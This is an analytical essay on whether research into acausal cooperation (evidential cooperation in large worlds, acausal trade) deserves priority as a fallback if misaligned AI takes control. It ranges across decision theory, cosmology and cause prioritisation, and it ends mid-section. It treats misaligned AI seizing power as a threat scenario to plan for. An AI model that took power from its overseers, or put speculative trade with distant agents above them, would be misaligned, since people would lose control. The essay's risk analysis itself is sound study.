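# How much priority acausal-cooperation work deserves as a fallback for AI risk

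## The question and the ideas it rests on

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate with or physically affect each other. Decision theorists have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly as a puzzle about rational choice. In the last decade, a few researchers who work on AI have proposed a practical use for it. If people build a powerful AI with the wrong goals and lose control of it, the way they built it may still influence what it does, including how well it cooperates with civilisations too distant for it ever to meet. These researchers suggest working in advance on making such cooperation go well. How much effort this deserves is a separate question, because the same people and money could go to preventing the loss of control.

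### Planning for failure

An AI is misaligned when its goals differ greatly from those its makers intended. Loss of control means that AI systems hold decisive power and humans can no longer correct or stop them. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt relays a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that the worst case is a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

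People close to the matter disagree about whether alignment research will succeed in time. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a campaigning essay from June 2026 in Persuasion, claims that no technical solution is in sight for controlling AI vastly more capable than humans. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes that developers can build AI safely. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks for legislation to slow the work down, while calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

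No binding halt to AI development exists. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that a bill to ban superintelligence permanently was introduced in the US Congress in September. But as of November, the American and Chinese governments had refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. The newest commitments concern internal controls and outside auditors at the companies that signed a White House accord, and date to 3 December according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

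A fallback strategy is work meant to improve the outcome if alignment fails and nobody manages to halt AI development. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), the researcher Lukas Finnveden considers a situation where alignment turns out to be very hard, coordination fails, and misaligned AI seizes power or at least has the option. He asks which misaligned AIs would be less bad than others, and whether people could have nudged development towards those. He says explicitly that every such scheme would be much worse than building AI that is aligned and accepts correction. Preparing a fallback can still deserve some share of the effort, even if alignment isn't hopeless, provided failure is likely enough.

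### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

The theory starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once, without communicating, to cooperate or defect. Suppose a player who cooperates gives the other player 2, and a player who defects keeps 1. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect for that reason, each gets 1 when they could have had 2.

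Now suppose the other player is a near-copy of the first, who was a perfect duplicate yesterday but has since eaten a different breakfast. The two weigh the same considerations in the same way, so they will very probably choose alike, although neither choice causes the other. Two theories of rational choice disagree about what to do in this case. Causal decision theory rates an act only by what it causes, so a player who follows it treats the duplicate's choice as already fixed and defects. Evidential decision theory rates an act by what one should expect given that one does it. A player who follows it cooperates, because they expect the duplicate to make the same choice they do.

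Let r be the correlation between the players' decisions, meaning how much one player's cooperating raises the probability that the other cooperates. For an exact copy r is 1, and for a stranger whose mind works quite differently it may be near 0. A player who cooperates gives up the 1 she could have kept and raises the amount she expects to receive by 2r. By evidential reasoning, the players are therefore alike enough for cooperating to be worthwhile when r is above one half.

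No experiment can settle whether evidential or causal decision theory is right. If a player cooperates with an exact copy and gets a payoff of 2, a causal decision theorist will answer that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so defecting would have brought 3. Caspar Oesterheld raises this point against his own position in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). He follows the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in tracing the dispute to what would have resulted from actions that nobody took. Anyone who wants to act on evidential reasoning therefore has to accept some doubt about the decision theory itself.

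Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, named this sort of cooperation "superrationality" in 1983. In Oesterheld's simplified version of his thought experiment, 20 people receive the same letter. Each can reply C to give every other participant $2, or D to get $5 themselves. They learn from the letter that the organiser chose them because they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. Each gets $5 if everyone replies D and 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone replies C. A lone defector among cooperators would get the most, $43. With 19 other players, cooperation can be worthwhile at a much weaker correlation than in the two-player game. Replying C costs $5 and brings 19 × $2 × r, where r is the correlation, so it is worthwhile once r exceeds 5/38, or about 0.13.

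Hofstadter ran a game like this with friends and colleagues. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, some for reasons unrelated to correlation. One cooperator had flipped a coin, and another, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, said he would feel better about cooperating. Oesterheld takes this as anecdotal evidence that people seldom reason superrationally.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld thinks that superrationality matters little among people on Earth. We usually have plenty of other evidence about what our neighbours will do, so our own choice adds little, and there are few enough of us that an act's ordinary effects tend to matter more than its correlation with what others do. This changes if the universe is very large, or if there are many universes. There may then be an enormous number of agents whom we can't observe or reach, and some of them may think about such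 problems much as we do, so even a weak correlation with each of them could add up.

He called the result multiverse-wide superrationality. It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). An agent practicing ECL helps the values of distant agents because its choice to do so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere choose to help its values.

In a simple example of acausal cooperation, civilisation A values music and civilisation B values forests. They are too far apart to exchange signals, but each has good reason to believe that something like the other exists. Forests are easy to grow where A lives, and music is easy to make where B lives, so each can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other values. If both produce what the other values, each gets 3 units of what it wants, rather than the 1 unit it would get if both produced for themselves.

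Suppose A thinks B will help with probability p if A helps, and with probability q if A does not. If A helps, it makes no music itself and expects 3p units from B. If A keeps to its own goal, it makes 1 unit and expects 3q from B. A therefore expects 3(p − q) − 1 more units from helping. The difference p − q is the correlation r, so helping is better for A when r is greater than 1/3, meaning that A's decision to help raises the probability of B helping by more than that amount.

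| B helps if A helps (p) | B helps if A does not (q) | r | A expects from helping | A expects from not helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

In the bottom row, B is quite likely to help, but A still does better by looking after itself. A's decision should rest on how much the chance that B helps depends on A's choice, not on how high that chance is. A causal decision theorist would put the dependence at zero in every row and never help.

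The 3 matters too, because cooperation needs gains from trade. If A could make only 1 unit of forest for each unit of music forgone, r would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. The gains are much larger in Oesterheld's own illustration. An agent who cares only about reducing suffering lives in a world with little suffering left. She can reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1, or create a flourishing society worth 100 to agents elsewhere who care about art, science and happiness. Somewhere else, an art lover lives in a world full of interesting things and neglected misery, which she can easily relieve. At 100 to 1, a correlation above 0.01 would be enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

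With more than two civilisations, none needs to find a partner that will return its help directly. A can help B, B can help C, and C can help A. A's decision gives evidence about whether agents like A help others at all. Oesterheld therefore proposes that every participant should maximise the same weighted sum of all participants' values, with weights that give each the same gain from the compromise.

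He also lists conditions. The distant agents must care about what happens in our part of the universe, and we must be able to guess roughly what they value and provide it. Their values must also be about outcomes, since an agent who cares only about keeping her own promises gains nothing from promises kept elsewhere. The correlation must also hold between agents who want different things, which is the most disputed part of the theory.

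### How acausal trade differs

Writers often mention ECL together with acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate exchange favours, each acting on a prediction or simulation of the other. Suppose that A and B could each run an accurate model of the other's mind. A might then adopt the policy of growing forests if and only if its model of B makes music in return, and B might adopt the policy of making music if and only if its model of A grows forests. Each then has an incentive to cooperate similar to the one in ordinary bargaining, because the other would notice a refusal.

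The difficulty is that to decide, A has to work out what B does, which means working out what B expects A to do, and so on without end. Oesterheld points to a 2014 result by Barasz and colleagues that solves this problem in some cases. It shows that two computer programs can rationally cooperate if they know each other's source code. If one party can observe what the other does, only the party being observed needs a model of the other.

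Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) doesn't require agents to model each other in detail, as acausal trade does. Their decisions are correlated because the agents are similar, so a civilisation can take part with only a rough idea of who else exists. Oesterheld recommends ECL to humans for this reason, and notes that discussions of acausal trade usually concern superintelligent AIs. In acausal trade, the agents' conditional policies create the correlation, which in principle could work between minds with little in common. This difference matters for misaligned AI, which might resemble very few agents elsewhere but be very good at predicting them.

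### What Oesterheld recommended in 2017

The 2017 paper has a chapter on what a person convinced by the argument should do. Oesterheld recommended spreading the idea, because every participant gains when more people join. He thought that someone who persuades two others to cooperate does twice as much as she would by cooperating alone, but he expected the supply of people willing to consider something so speculative to run out fairly soon. He also called for research on how to construct the compromise, what distant cooperators value, and which interventions serve them best.

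He considered two approaches to AI. One was to try to give an AI the compromise values directly, by having it identify superrational agents across the universe and aggregate their goals. He thought this might be no harder than extracting human goals, but if the theory of ECL is wrong, the AI will spend our resources on the wishes of aliens and we will get nothing back.

The alternative, which he preferred, was to give an AI good values together with a sound decision theory, and let it discover ECL for itself. It could then correct its makers' mistakes about the compromise, and stop compromising if it found that no one else was out there. He judged that decision theory, and ways of implementing it in AI systems, were both neglected, and wrote that work there might be among the most effective options effective altruists had considered. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the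 ways of doing the most good with given resources.)

Oesterheld used a short calculation to argue that an AI with the right decision theory would still need the right values, even if it would adopt the common compromise whatever values it started with. If m civilisations of equal power join the compromise, each one's AI contributes a share of 1/m to the values that all m AIs then serve. Each contribution's total influence is m × 1/m = 1, the same as if each AI had kept to its own values, so choosing an AI's values matters as much as it would without the compromise. On this reckoning, cooperation adds to the worth of alignment but can't replace it.

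That chapter covers misaligned AI in one paragraph at the end. Oesterheld wrote that even an AI with the wrong goals might trade with other civilisations, so its makers should prepare backup goals that lend themselves to compromise, in case the attempt to load human values fails. Elsewhere in the chapter, he rated making AI failures less harmful in general as worth investigating but unlikely to be a top intervention. His high hopes were for decision theory in AI broadly, mainly in AIs that also had good values, so they are not an estimate of what the fallback is worth.

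### Shaping an AI that may turn out misaligned

Later writers proposed acausal-cooperation interventions as a fallback. These are changes to how people build an AI that make it more likely to engage well in ECL or acausal trade, even if it is misaligned. The proposals fall into three kinds.

One option is to steer AIs towards a decision theory that recommends ECL. An AI that reasons causally will decline every deal of the kind A and B could make, while one that reasons evidentially may accept a deal if the correlation is high enough. Influencing how a misaligned AI reasons can therefore affect whether distant civilisations gain anything from its existence.

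*Developers could avoid giving AIs traits that block compromise.* The clearest case is spite, a preference for frustrating what others want for its own sake. A spiteful AI in A's position would count B's forests as a loss and might give up resources to prevent them. Forethought notes that such preferences can arise naturally, as sadism in humans shows. The same list includes two traits to encourage. One is diminishing returns to resources, because an AI that gains little from its millionth star system can give it up more easily than one that values each star system as much as the last. The other is "porous" values, a term Oesterheld takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for goals that leave other value systems as much room to benefit as possible.

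*Keep it from hasty early commitments.* In many negotiations, the first party to commit to a hard demand forces the other to choose between giving in and conflict. Agents who can predict each other from afar may each see an advantage in committing before they have thought it through, and two rash commitments can be incompatible. Learning too early is a related danger. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden explains that someone who uses evidential decision theory can only influence what she has not yet learned. In the example, once A knows for certain that B has chosen forests, nothing A does is evidence about B's choice, so r falls to zero and A no longer has a reason to keep the deal. Finnveden tentatively suggests keeping early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent.

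This last suggestion is in tension with work on decision theory, because it would delay the reasoning that leads to ECL, while that work would incline an AI towards it. The two are compatible if an AI can acquire the disposition early and deliberate later, but a careless attempt at either could undo the other. Finnveden warns that when the aim is to cooperate with distant misaligned AIs, it is hard to tell which changes would help and which would do harm.

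Finnveden describes several ways this work could benefit the humans who do it. A misaligned AI might spare humanity, and leave it a solar system to live in, if agents far away care about the survival of civilisations like ours and the AI wants their cooperation. It might also trade with distant civilisations and avoid conflict with them. Part of that gain counts for us directly, in proportion to value overlap, which is how much we care about a benefit to another civilisation's values as a fraction of how much we care about the same benefit to our own. The rest depends on applying ECL a second time, to ourselves. If we make our AI a good partner for others, that is evidence that other civilisations in our position do the same, and some of their AIs may then serve values like ours.

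### The case for priority

People who compare causes usually rank them by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that would come from solving a given share of the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more researcher or dollar increases the effort. Multiplying the three gives the good done per unit of "marginal effort", meaning per additional researcher or dollar. One more researcher increases the effort by 10% in a field of ten but by only 0.1% in a field of a thousand, so a tiny field can come out ahead of a far more important one. However, a field can also be tiny because there is little anyone can do in it.

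The importance of a fallback strategy depends partly on how likely it is to be needed. For example, if loss of control has a 20% probability, an improvement that takes effect only after that happens is worth a fifth of what it would be worth if loss of control were certain.

Put in these terms, the argument for giving acausal-cooperation interventions priority has five premises:

1. The world is very large, and we care about what happens in distant parts of it, including parts that we can never affect causally.
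2. Decisions correlate across different values, strongly enough for helping others to pay.
3. By our values, a cooperative misaligned AI would be worth much more than an uncooperative one.
4. Training can produce the cooperative kind, and the disposition lasts.
5. Marginal effort spent here does more good than the same effort spent on the alternatives.

The three kinds of intervention depend on these premises to different degrees. Giving an AI an evidential decision theory achieves little unless the correlations in premise 2 exist. Removing spite could help even without them, because a misaligned AI may also interact causally with humans who still have a realistic chance against it, other AIs on Earth, or aliens it meets in space. Someone who rejects ECL altogether could therefore still support work on removing spite.

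Premise 5, unlike the others, is a comparison. A reader could accept the first four and still think the next researcher should work on alignment, a halt, or a different fallback.

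## Whether the world is large enough, and whether distant parts of it matter to us

The premise about a very large world contains three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that the universe holds very many civilisations beyond our causal reach, the second is that some of them reason about cooperation as we do, and the third is that we care what happens there. Someone can accept any of these and reject the others, and cosmologists can help only with the first.

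### What cosmology supports

We can see about 46 billion light-years in every direction, because light from further away has not had time to reach us. We have to infer what lies beyond, mostly from the curvature of space. Closed space curves back on itself, like the surface of a sphere, and has a finite volume. In the simplest models, flat space and open space (which curves like a saddle) go on forever. Flat space could also be finite if it wraps around, so that a traveller who kept going would return to her starting point.

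Cosmologists express the curvature of space as a number that is zero for flat space, positive for open space and negative for closed space. *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025) combines the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light we can detect, with observations of nearer objects and puts the number at 0.0019 ± 0.0015, which is consistent with flat space. If space is closed, its radius of curvature exceeds 343 billion light-years with 95% confidence. A closed universe of that radius would have nearly 2,000 times the volume of the part we can see.

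Later results from DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps distant galaxies, slightly favour open space. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) finds a preference for open space of about 2.4 standard deviations when it adds microwave background data, but less than 2 under another analysis of that background. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) finds a preference of 2.0 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty, and still counts the data as consistent with flat space. According to *It's All Ok* (2025), a preference of this size corresponds to a radius of curvature of about 21 Hubble lengths, or roughly 300 billion light-years.

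The main evidence for closed space came from the Planck satellite, whose microwave background data alone favoured it by more than 3 standard deviations. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) calls Planck the "historical outlier" and finds no robust sign of curvature in most other measurements. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) points out that the strength of the preference for either closed or open space depends partly on assumptions about how the universe expanded. ECL doesn't depend on how this turns out, since flat and open space are both infinite in the simplest models. All these inferences assume that space further out resembles the part we can see.

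A large universe need not contain many civilisations. If a closed universe has 2,000 regions the size of the one we can see, and a civilisation arises in one region out of a hundred, there are about 20 of them, but at one in a million we are probably alone. An infinite universe with similar physics throughout would contain infinitely many civilisations, however rare they are, because our existence shows that one can arise, and anything with a fixed chance of happening in each region happens infinitely many times.

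The world may also be large because of inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion in the first moments of the universe. Many cosmologists use inflation to explain why space looks so flat. In some versions, called eternal inflation, the expansion stops in some places but continues elsewhere, and each place where it stops becomes a separate universe. These universes may differ in their particles and physical constants. Many would be lifeless, but their number would have no limit.

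The many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, is another way the world could be large. On this reading, when a quantum event has several possible outcomes, all of them occur, each in its own branch of reality. Oesterheld notes that this version gives even causal decision theorists some reason to cooperate. Someone who commits today to cooperating with her near-copies causes the copies that split off tomorrow to inherit the commitment. She cannot influence aliens in distant galaxies this way. However, people in recently split branches mostly want the same things we do, so there is less to gain from trading with them.

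ECL needs only one of these versions to be true. Oesterheld considers a spatially infinite universe sufficient, and Finnveden thinks that caring about a spatially large universe is enough. Someone who finds many-worlds absurd and eternal inflation untestable can therefore still accept most of the case for ECL. A still larger world can be a problem. If every possible world exists, as some philosophers believe, everything happens somewhere whatever we do, and Oesterheld observes that no action then seems better than any other.

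An infinite universe would also contain exact copies of us. They would certainly reason as we do, but they would want what we want, so we would have nothing to trade with them. ECL needs civilisations that think about cooperation as we do but have different goals. Such civilisations are easy to believe in if the universe is infinite, but astronomical observations cannot settle how strongly their decisions correlate with ours.

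### Caring about places we can never reach

Suppose a person accepted that her choices acausally affected an enormous number of worlds quite unlike her own. Finnveden says she has "universe-wide values" if most of the impact she cared about would then be in those worlds. Someone who thinks that suffering is equally bad wherever it happens has universe-wide values, while someone who cares only about her family and her city does not.

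Few people act as if what happens far away matters much to them. Oesterheld points out that most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give little to charity, and that when they do give, they tend to prefer local causes even though the money would achieve more in poor countries. This is indirect evidence, since hardly anybody has had to form a view about other galaxies.

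How concern adds up matters more here than how strong it is. Suppose someone cares about a distant life a thousandth as much as about a nearby one. If each additional distant life counts the same to her, a million of them matter a thousand times as much as one nearby life, and in a large enough world her values are universe-wide. If her concern levels off after the first few thousand distant lives, it will not dominate however many worlds there are. Oesterheld describes a civilisation of mathematicians who want each important theorem to be known somewhere but see no value in anyone discovering it a second time, so their concern levels off immediately. In an infinite world, each important theorem may already be known somewhere, in which case nobody could do anything more for the mathematicians.

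Most people have a mixture of values. Finnveden considers this the realistic case and addresses his advice to whichever part of the mixture is universe-wide. If someone devotes a tenth of her resources to the impartial good, ECL would affect how she spends that tenth. He leaves open whether such internal compromises make it harder to cooperate with agents whose values are entirely universe-wide.

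Cooperation can produce large gains even if people care only a little about what happens across the universe. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it with either simulations of themselves or a common good that everyone values. Suppose each person values a galaxy of her own simulations at 1 and any galaxy devoted to the common good at 0.001. If she considers only her own galaxy, she should choose the simulations. But if all million people choose the common good, each gets 1,000. Evidential reasoning favors the common good if her choosing it raises the probability that each other person does too by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

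A person who cares only about what happens locally gains nothing when distant civilisations flourish. She may still want a misaligned AI to practise ECL, in the hope that it would then spare humanity. For this to work, the AI has to care about distant places, and Finnveden warns that AIs may not have universe-wide values by default. Some of the AI's distant partners would also have to prefer the survival of a civilisation like ours to anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources.

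The partners must also care about what happens in our region. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who are excellent at decision theory but care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, so we can do nothing for them, however closely their reasoning matches ours.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

More philosophers accept causal decision theory than evidential decision theory, and someone who is certain of the causal theory will dismiss most of ECL, however large the universe is. But few people should be certain of it. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who is unsure which theory is right should usually follow the evidential one, even if she thinks the causal one is much more likely.

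The main example is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and Box B contains either ten doses or none. A woman may take B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put ten doses in B if they expected her to take B alone, and left it empty otherwise.

Causal decision theory implies that the woman should take both boxes, because this saves one more life whatever B contains. Evidential decision theory implies that she should take only B, because she can then expect to save 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, compared with 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives if she takes both. The better choice saves one more life on the causal theory and 8.8 more in expectation on the evidential theory.

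If she gives the evidential theory only a 1% chance of being right and weights each theory's stakes by its probability, taking B alone scores 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 and taking both scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so she takes both. Now suppose other agents elsewhere face similar choices, and her taking B alone raises the probability that each of them does the same by one percentage point. Each agent then adds 0.01 × 8.8 lives to the evidential stakes. The causal stakes stay at one life, because she causes nothing elsewhere.

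| Correlated agents elsewhere | Evidential stakes (lives) | Weighted at 1% | Causal stakes weighted at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 | 0.088 | 0.99 |
| 1,025 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 889 | 8.9 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 88,009 | 880 | 0.99 |

With more than 1,025 such agents, she should take B alone. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Earth alone could supply that many. They cite Bostrom's estimate that Earth could sustain 10 quadrillion human lives over the course of the future, and some of those people will presumably think about such problems as she does.

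The argument depends on hedging, which means giving weight to a theory one thinks is probably false. Hedging is attractive in one of their cases, where one box holds a stick of gum and the other holds a million doses of the cure if the predictor expected the person to take that box alone. Even someone fairly confident in causal decision theory may feel that she should leave the gum. In a study the researchers ran with other coauthors, people were more likely to take only one box when the evidential stakes were higher. Stakes are also easier to compare here than between rival moral theories, because causal and evidential decision theory can use the same values and differ only in which probabilities they use.

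But anyone who hedges needs a rule for hedging, and should presumably be uncertain about that rule too, and about the rule for handling that uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and don't solve it. They conclude only that if people ought to hedge, altruists should generally act as evidential decision theory recommends.

There may also be "evil twins", agents who reason as the woman does but want the opposite. If her choice is evidence that they will choose the same way and get more of what they want, that is a reason against making it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that it would be a striking coincidence if the good and bad effects balanced exactly, so the evidential stakes will be large in one direction or the other. But if she has no idea which direction, the net effect she should expect is zero, even if the actual effects don't balance. She needs some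 reason to expect more allies than enemies, and she has a modest one, because she is herself an agent who reasons this way and has her values, and she knows of none with the opposite values.

### Infinite worlds

Value is hard to add up in an infinite world. Suppose infinitely many agents decide as the woman does. Each saves ten lives if they all take one box, and one life if they all take two. In standard arithmetic the total is infinite either way, so her choice appears to make no difference. Gains from trade also disappear, because three units for each of infinitely many civilisations add up to no more than one unit for each. Ordinary altruism has a similar difficulty, since saving one more life doesn't increase an infinite total.

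One repair compares the value of two worlds within ever larger spheres centered on the agent. If one world contains more value than the other in every sphere beyond a certain size, it is better. The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a principle of this kind, and Frank Arntzenius adapted it to choices by replacing value with expected value. In a sphere containing k copies of the woman, 10k lives are saved if they take one box and k if they take both, so taking one box is better. Bostrom proposed a different repair using hyperreal numbers, an extension of ordinary numbers in which some infinite quantities are larger than others. MacAskill and colleagues find that the Wager works under both repairs.

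Both repairs have problems. The expanding spheres make a world's value depend on where people are, so moving the same people around can reverse the ranking even if no one's life goes better or worse. This conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. But Amanda Askell has shown that the Pareto principle and some other plausible assumptions together imply that a great many infinite worlds can't be compared at all. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that people who want to avoid this widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the Wager. Oesterheld expects that a solution will preserve most conclusions from the finite case. That seems a reasonable working assumption, since without it there would be little basis for choosing any altruistic project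 over another.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

In an infinite world, the Wager works with any credence in evidential decision theory above zero, because a large enough sphere will contain enough correlated agents to make up for a low credence. One objection is that this lets tiny probabilities of huge stakes decide everything. Philosophers call such cases Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but he can always name a reward large enough for the expected value to favour handing over the wallet.

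Defenders of ECL can reply that its two main assumptions are far more plausible than the mugger's promise. A very large universe is a mainstream hypothesis in cosmology, and evidential decision theory has serious support among specialists. On this view, someone who acts on ECL because they give it a 10% chance of being right is taking an ordinary gamble.

The reply also covers the worry that our influence on any one civilisation is tiny. If each of a million civilisations has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of changing its decision along with ours, we should expect about a thousand to do so, and the chance that none does is negligible. The bet is a long shot only if the small chance applies to all of them at once. A low credence in evidential decision theory works this way, because if the theory is wrong, our choice gains us nothing anywhere. The bet resembles buying insurance at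 a credence of 1% and paying the mugger at one in a trillion. The Wager's arithmetic would favour the bet at either figure, so anyone who would accept it at 1% but refuse it at one in a trillion needs a separate rule for small probabilities.

Oesterheld similarly argues that even someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance that other civilisations exist should plan mainly for the case where they do, because her decisions matter much more in that case. He notes that the argument reverses for people who want to raise average welfare, because one civilisation can shift the average far more in a small world.

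### A larger world multiplies alignment work too

If our decisions are evidence about what other civilisations do, that applies to all of our decisions, so a vast world does not necessarily make acausal cooperation an overwhelming priority. Soto (2024), in *Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions*, adds this effect to a model of the value of different kinds of AI work. For example, our putting a researcher on alignment may be evidence that more civilisations like ours do the same. Some of them share our values, and their success is worth as much to us as our own.

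Suppose a year of alignment work is worth 10 units to the values of the civilisation that does it, and a year of cooperation work is worth 6 units to the values of others. Suppose also that one civilisation in a hundred shares our values, and that we don't care what the rest want. Our choice raises the probability that each other civilisation makes the same choice by 0.1 percentage points. The benefits of cooperation work are spread evenly across all civilisations, so a hundredth of the benefits go to values like ours.

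| Other civilisations | Value to us of alignment work | Value to us of cooperation work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 110 | 60 | 0.55 |
| 100 million | 10,010 | 6,000 | 0.60 |

Cooperation work has no value if there is no one else to cooperate with. As the number of civilisations grows, the direct effect of our own alignment work becomes a smaller part of the total, so the relative value of cooperation work rises. It levels off at 6 to 10 and is the same for a hundred million civilisations as for infinitely many.

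Cooperation work can be worth more than alignment work only if there are gains from trade. If a year of cooperation work were worth 12 units to others instead of 6, it would overtake alignment work at about half a million civilisations, and the ratio would level off at 1.2. A year of cooperation work would then have to do more for other civilisations' values than a year of alignment work does for a civilisation's own. The example also assumes that our choice is equally good evidence about civilisations that share our values and those that don't. If it is weaker evidence about those that don't, cooperation does worse.

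The Wager doesn't alter this result. It can persuade someone to reason evidentially despite her doubts, but she then has to multiply the value of alignment work as well.

### What keeps its value in a small world

If no civilisations exist beyond our reach, a disposition towards ECL achieves little, but removing spite could still improve how a misaligned AI deals with aliens it physically meets. Finnveden also has such meetings in mind when he suggests avoiding values that rule out compromise, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*.

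Such meetings may be fairly likely. Finnveden cites an old estimate of his, which implies that aliens would eventually reach about two-thirds of the space that humanity could reach before them. If so, an AI that expanded from Earth would have neighbours across much of its territory.

Measurements of the curvature of the universe make it unlikely that aliens exist within our reach but not beyond it. Even a closed universe would probably have nearly 2,000 times the volume of the part we can see, and an AI could reach only a fraction of that part. If civilisations are common enough for an AI to meet one, there are probably thousands that it will never meet. If there are no distant civilisations, there are probably no nearby ones either, so removing spite from an AI would mainly benefit humans and other AIs on Earth.

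The possibility that an AI could meet aliens is therefore more useful as a hedge against a different failure, in which distant civilisations exist but their decisions don't correlate with ours. In that case, removing spite would still help, and so would preventing hasty commitments, since parties who meet in space can also make incompatible demands. Shielding an AI from early knowledge about distant civilisations would no longer serve a purpose, since there would be no correlation to protect.

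## Whether decisions correlate across different values

The case for the fallback can draw on two correlations. The first is between our decisions and those of distant civilisations. If our decision to build a cooperative AI is evidence that they make the same decision, we have a reason to care what our AI does for their values. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an introduction to ECL, starts from this correlation in its argument for making AIs cooperative, whether or not they are aligned. The second is between our AI's decisions and those of distant agents. If the AI's decision to help them is evidence that they will help it, the AI has a reason to cooperate, whatever its goals are.

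The decisions of very capable AIs could correlate with each other even if human decisions don't correlate with anyone else's, and the reverse is also possible. For example, humans may reason too erratically for our decisions to be evidence about other agents' decisions, while very capable AIs may all settle on much the same way of deciding.

| | The AI's decisions correlate with those of distant agents | The AI's decisions do not |
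|---|---|---|
| **Our decisions correlate with those of distant civilisations** | The AI has reason to trade, and we have reason to value what its partners gain | We have reason to help distant values, but the AI has none |
| **Our decisions do not** | The AI has reason to trade, but we gain only if we share its partners' values or they care about our survival | Neither we nor the AI have reason to cooperate |

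We gain nothing from what distant agents do for the AI in return, because we don't share its goals. We care about what the AI does here, and to cooperate it only has to believe that its decisions correlate with those of its partners.

### If causal decision theory is right

A causal decision theorist ignores both correlations. But the AI's behaviour depends on which decision theory it follows, not on which one is correct. Someone who accepts causal decision theory can therefore have a causal reason to build an AI that rejects it.

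Suppose she values a unit of forest a fifth as much as a unit of what she most wants, and a misaligned AI wants only to compute digits of pi. If the AI reasons causally, it spends everything on digits, which are worthless to her. If it reasons evidentially, and thinks that enough distant forest-lovers will compute digits in return, it grows some forests here. By building the second AI she causes forests to exist. Her decision theory only forbids her to count her choice as evidence about what other civilisations build. (Developers may not get an evidential AI by default. Reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against copies can push a model towards causal reasoning, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*.)

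The dispute between the theories matters more for our own correlation with distant civilisations, and philosophers have not settled it. Arif Ahmed argues against the causal theory with a pair of bets on the statement that the past was such as to cause the person now to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the statement is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $10 if it is false. The past is already fixed, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 either way, so Ahmed thinks a causal decision theorist has to take Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, the statement is false and she loses $1. If she took Bet 2, the statement would be true and she would win $1.

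In 2021, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer added another argument by constructing a series of bets on which a causal decision theorist is sure to lose money, because she judges a choice differently beforehand than when she makes it.

Causal decision theorists can answer that Ahmed's bets may not be a genuine decision problem, and that someone who makes a plan and sticks to it avoids the sure loss. They can also question our intuitions about near-copies, since we have a lifetime's experience of causes mattering but none of playing against a near-copy.

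Rejecting causal decision theory is not enough to justify ECL either. Functional decision theory, another rival, relies on a logical connection between two agents' choices, like the one between two calculators working on the same sum. The theory has no clear formal statement, so nobody can say for certain whether this connection extends from exact copies to near-copies, let alone to agents with different goals.

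The Evidentialist's Wager may persuade someone to act on evidential reasoning despite these doubts, but only if correlated agents exist. Those agents probably also have to take acausal reasoning seriously. A person who helps distant civilisations because of ECL decides through reasoning that most people never follow, so her decision is poor evidence about what agents who don't reason that way will do.

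### Different goals, similar reasoning

In an introduction to ECL for the Foundational Research Institute, Lukas Gloor states a key assumption, that an agent's values do not strongly affect how it makes decisions. If they did, the agents whose choices matched ours would mostly share our goals, leaving little to trade.

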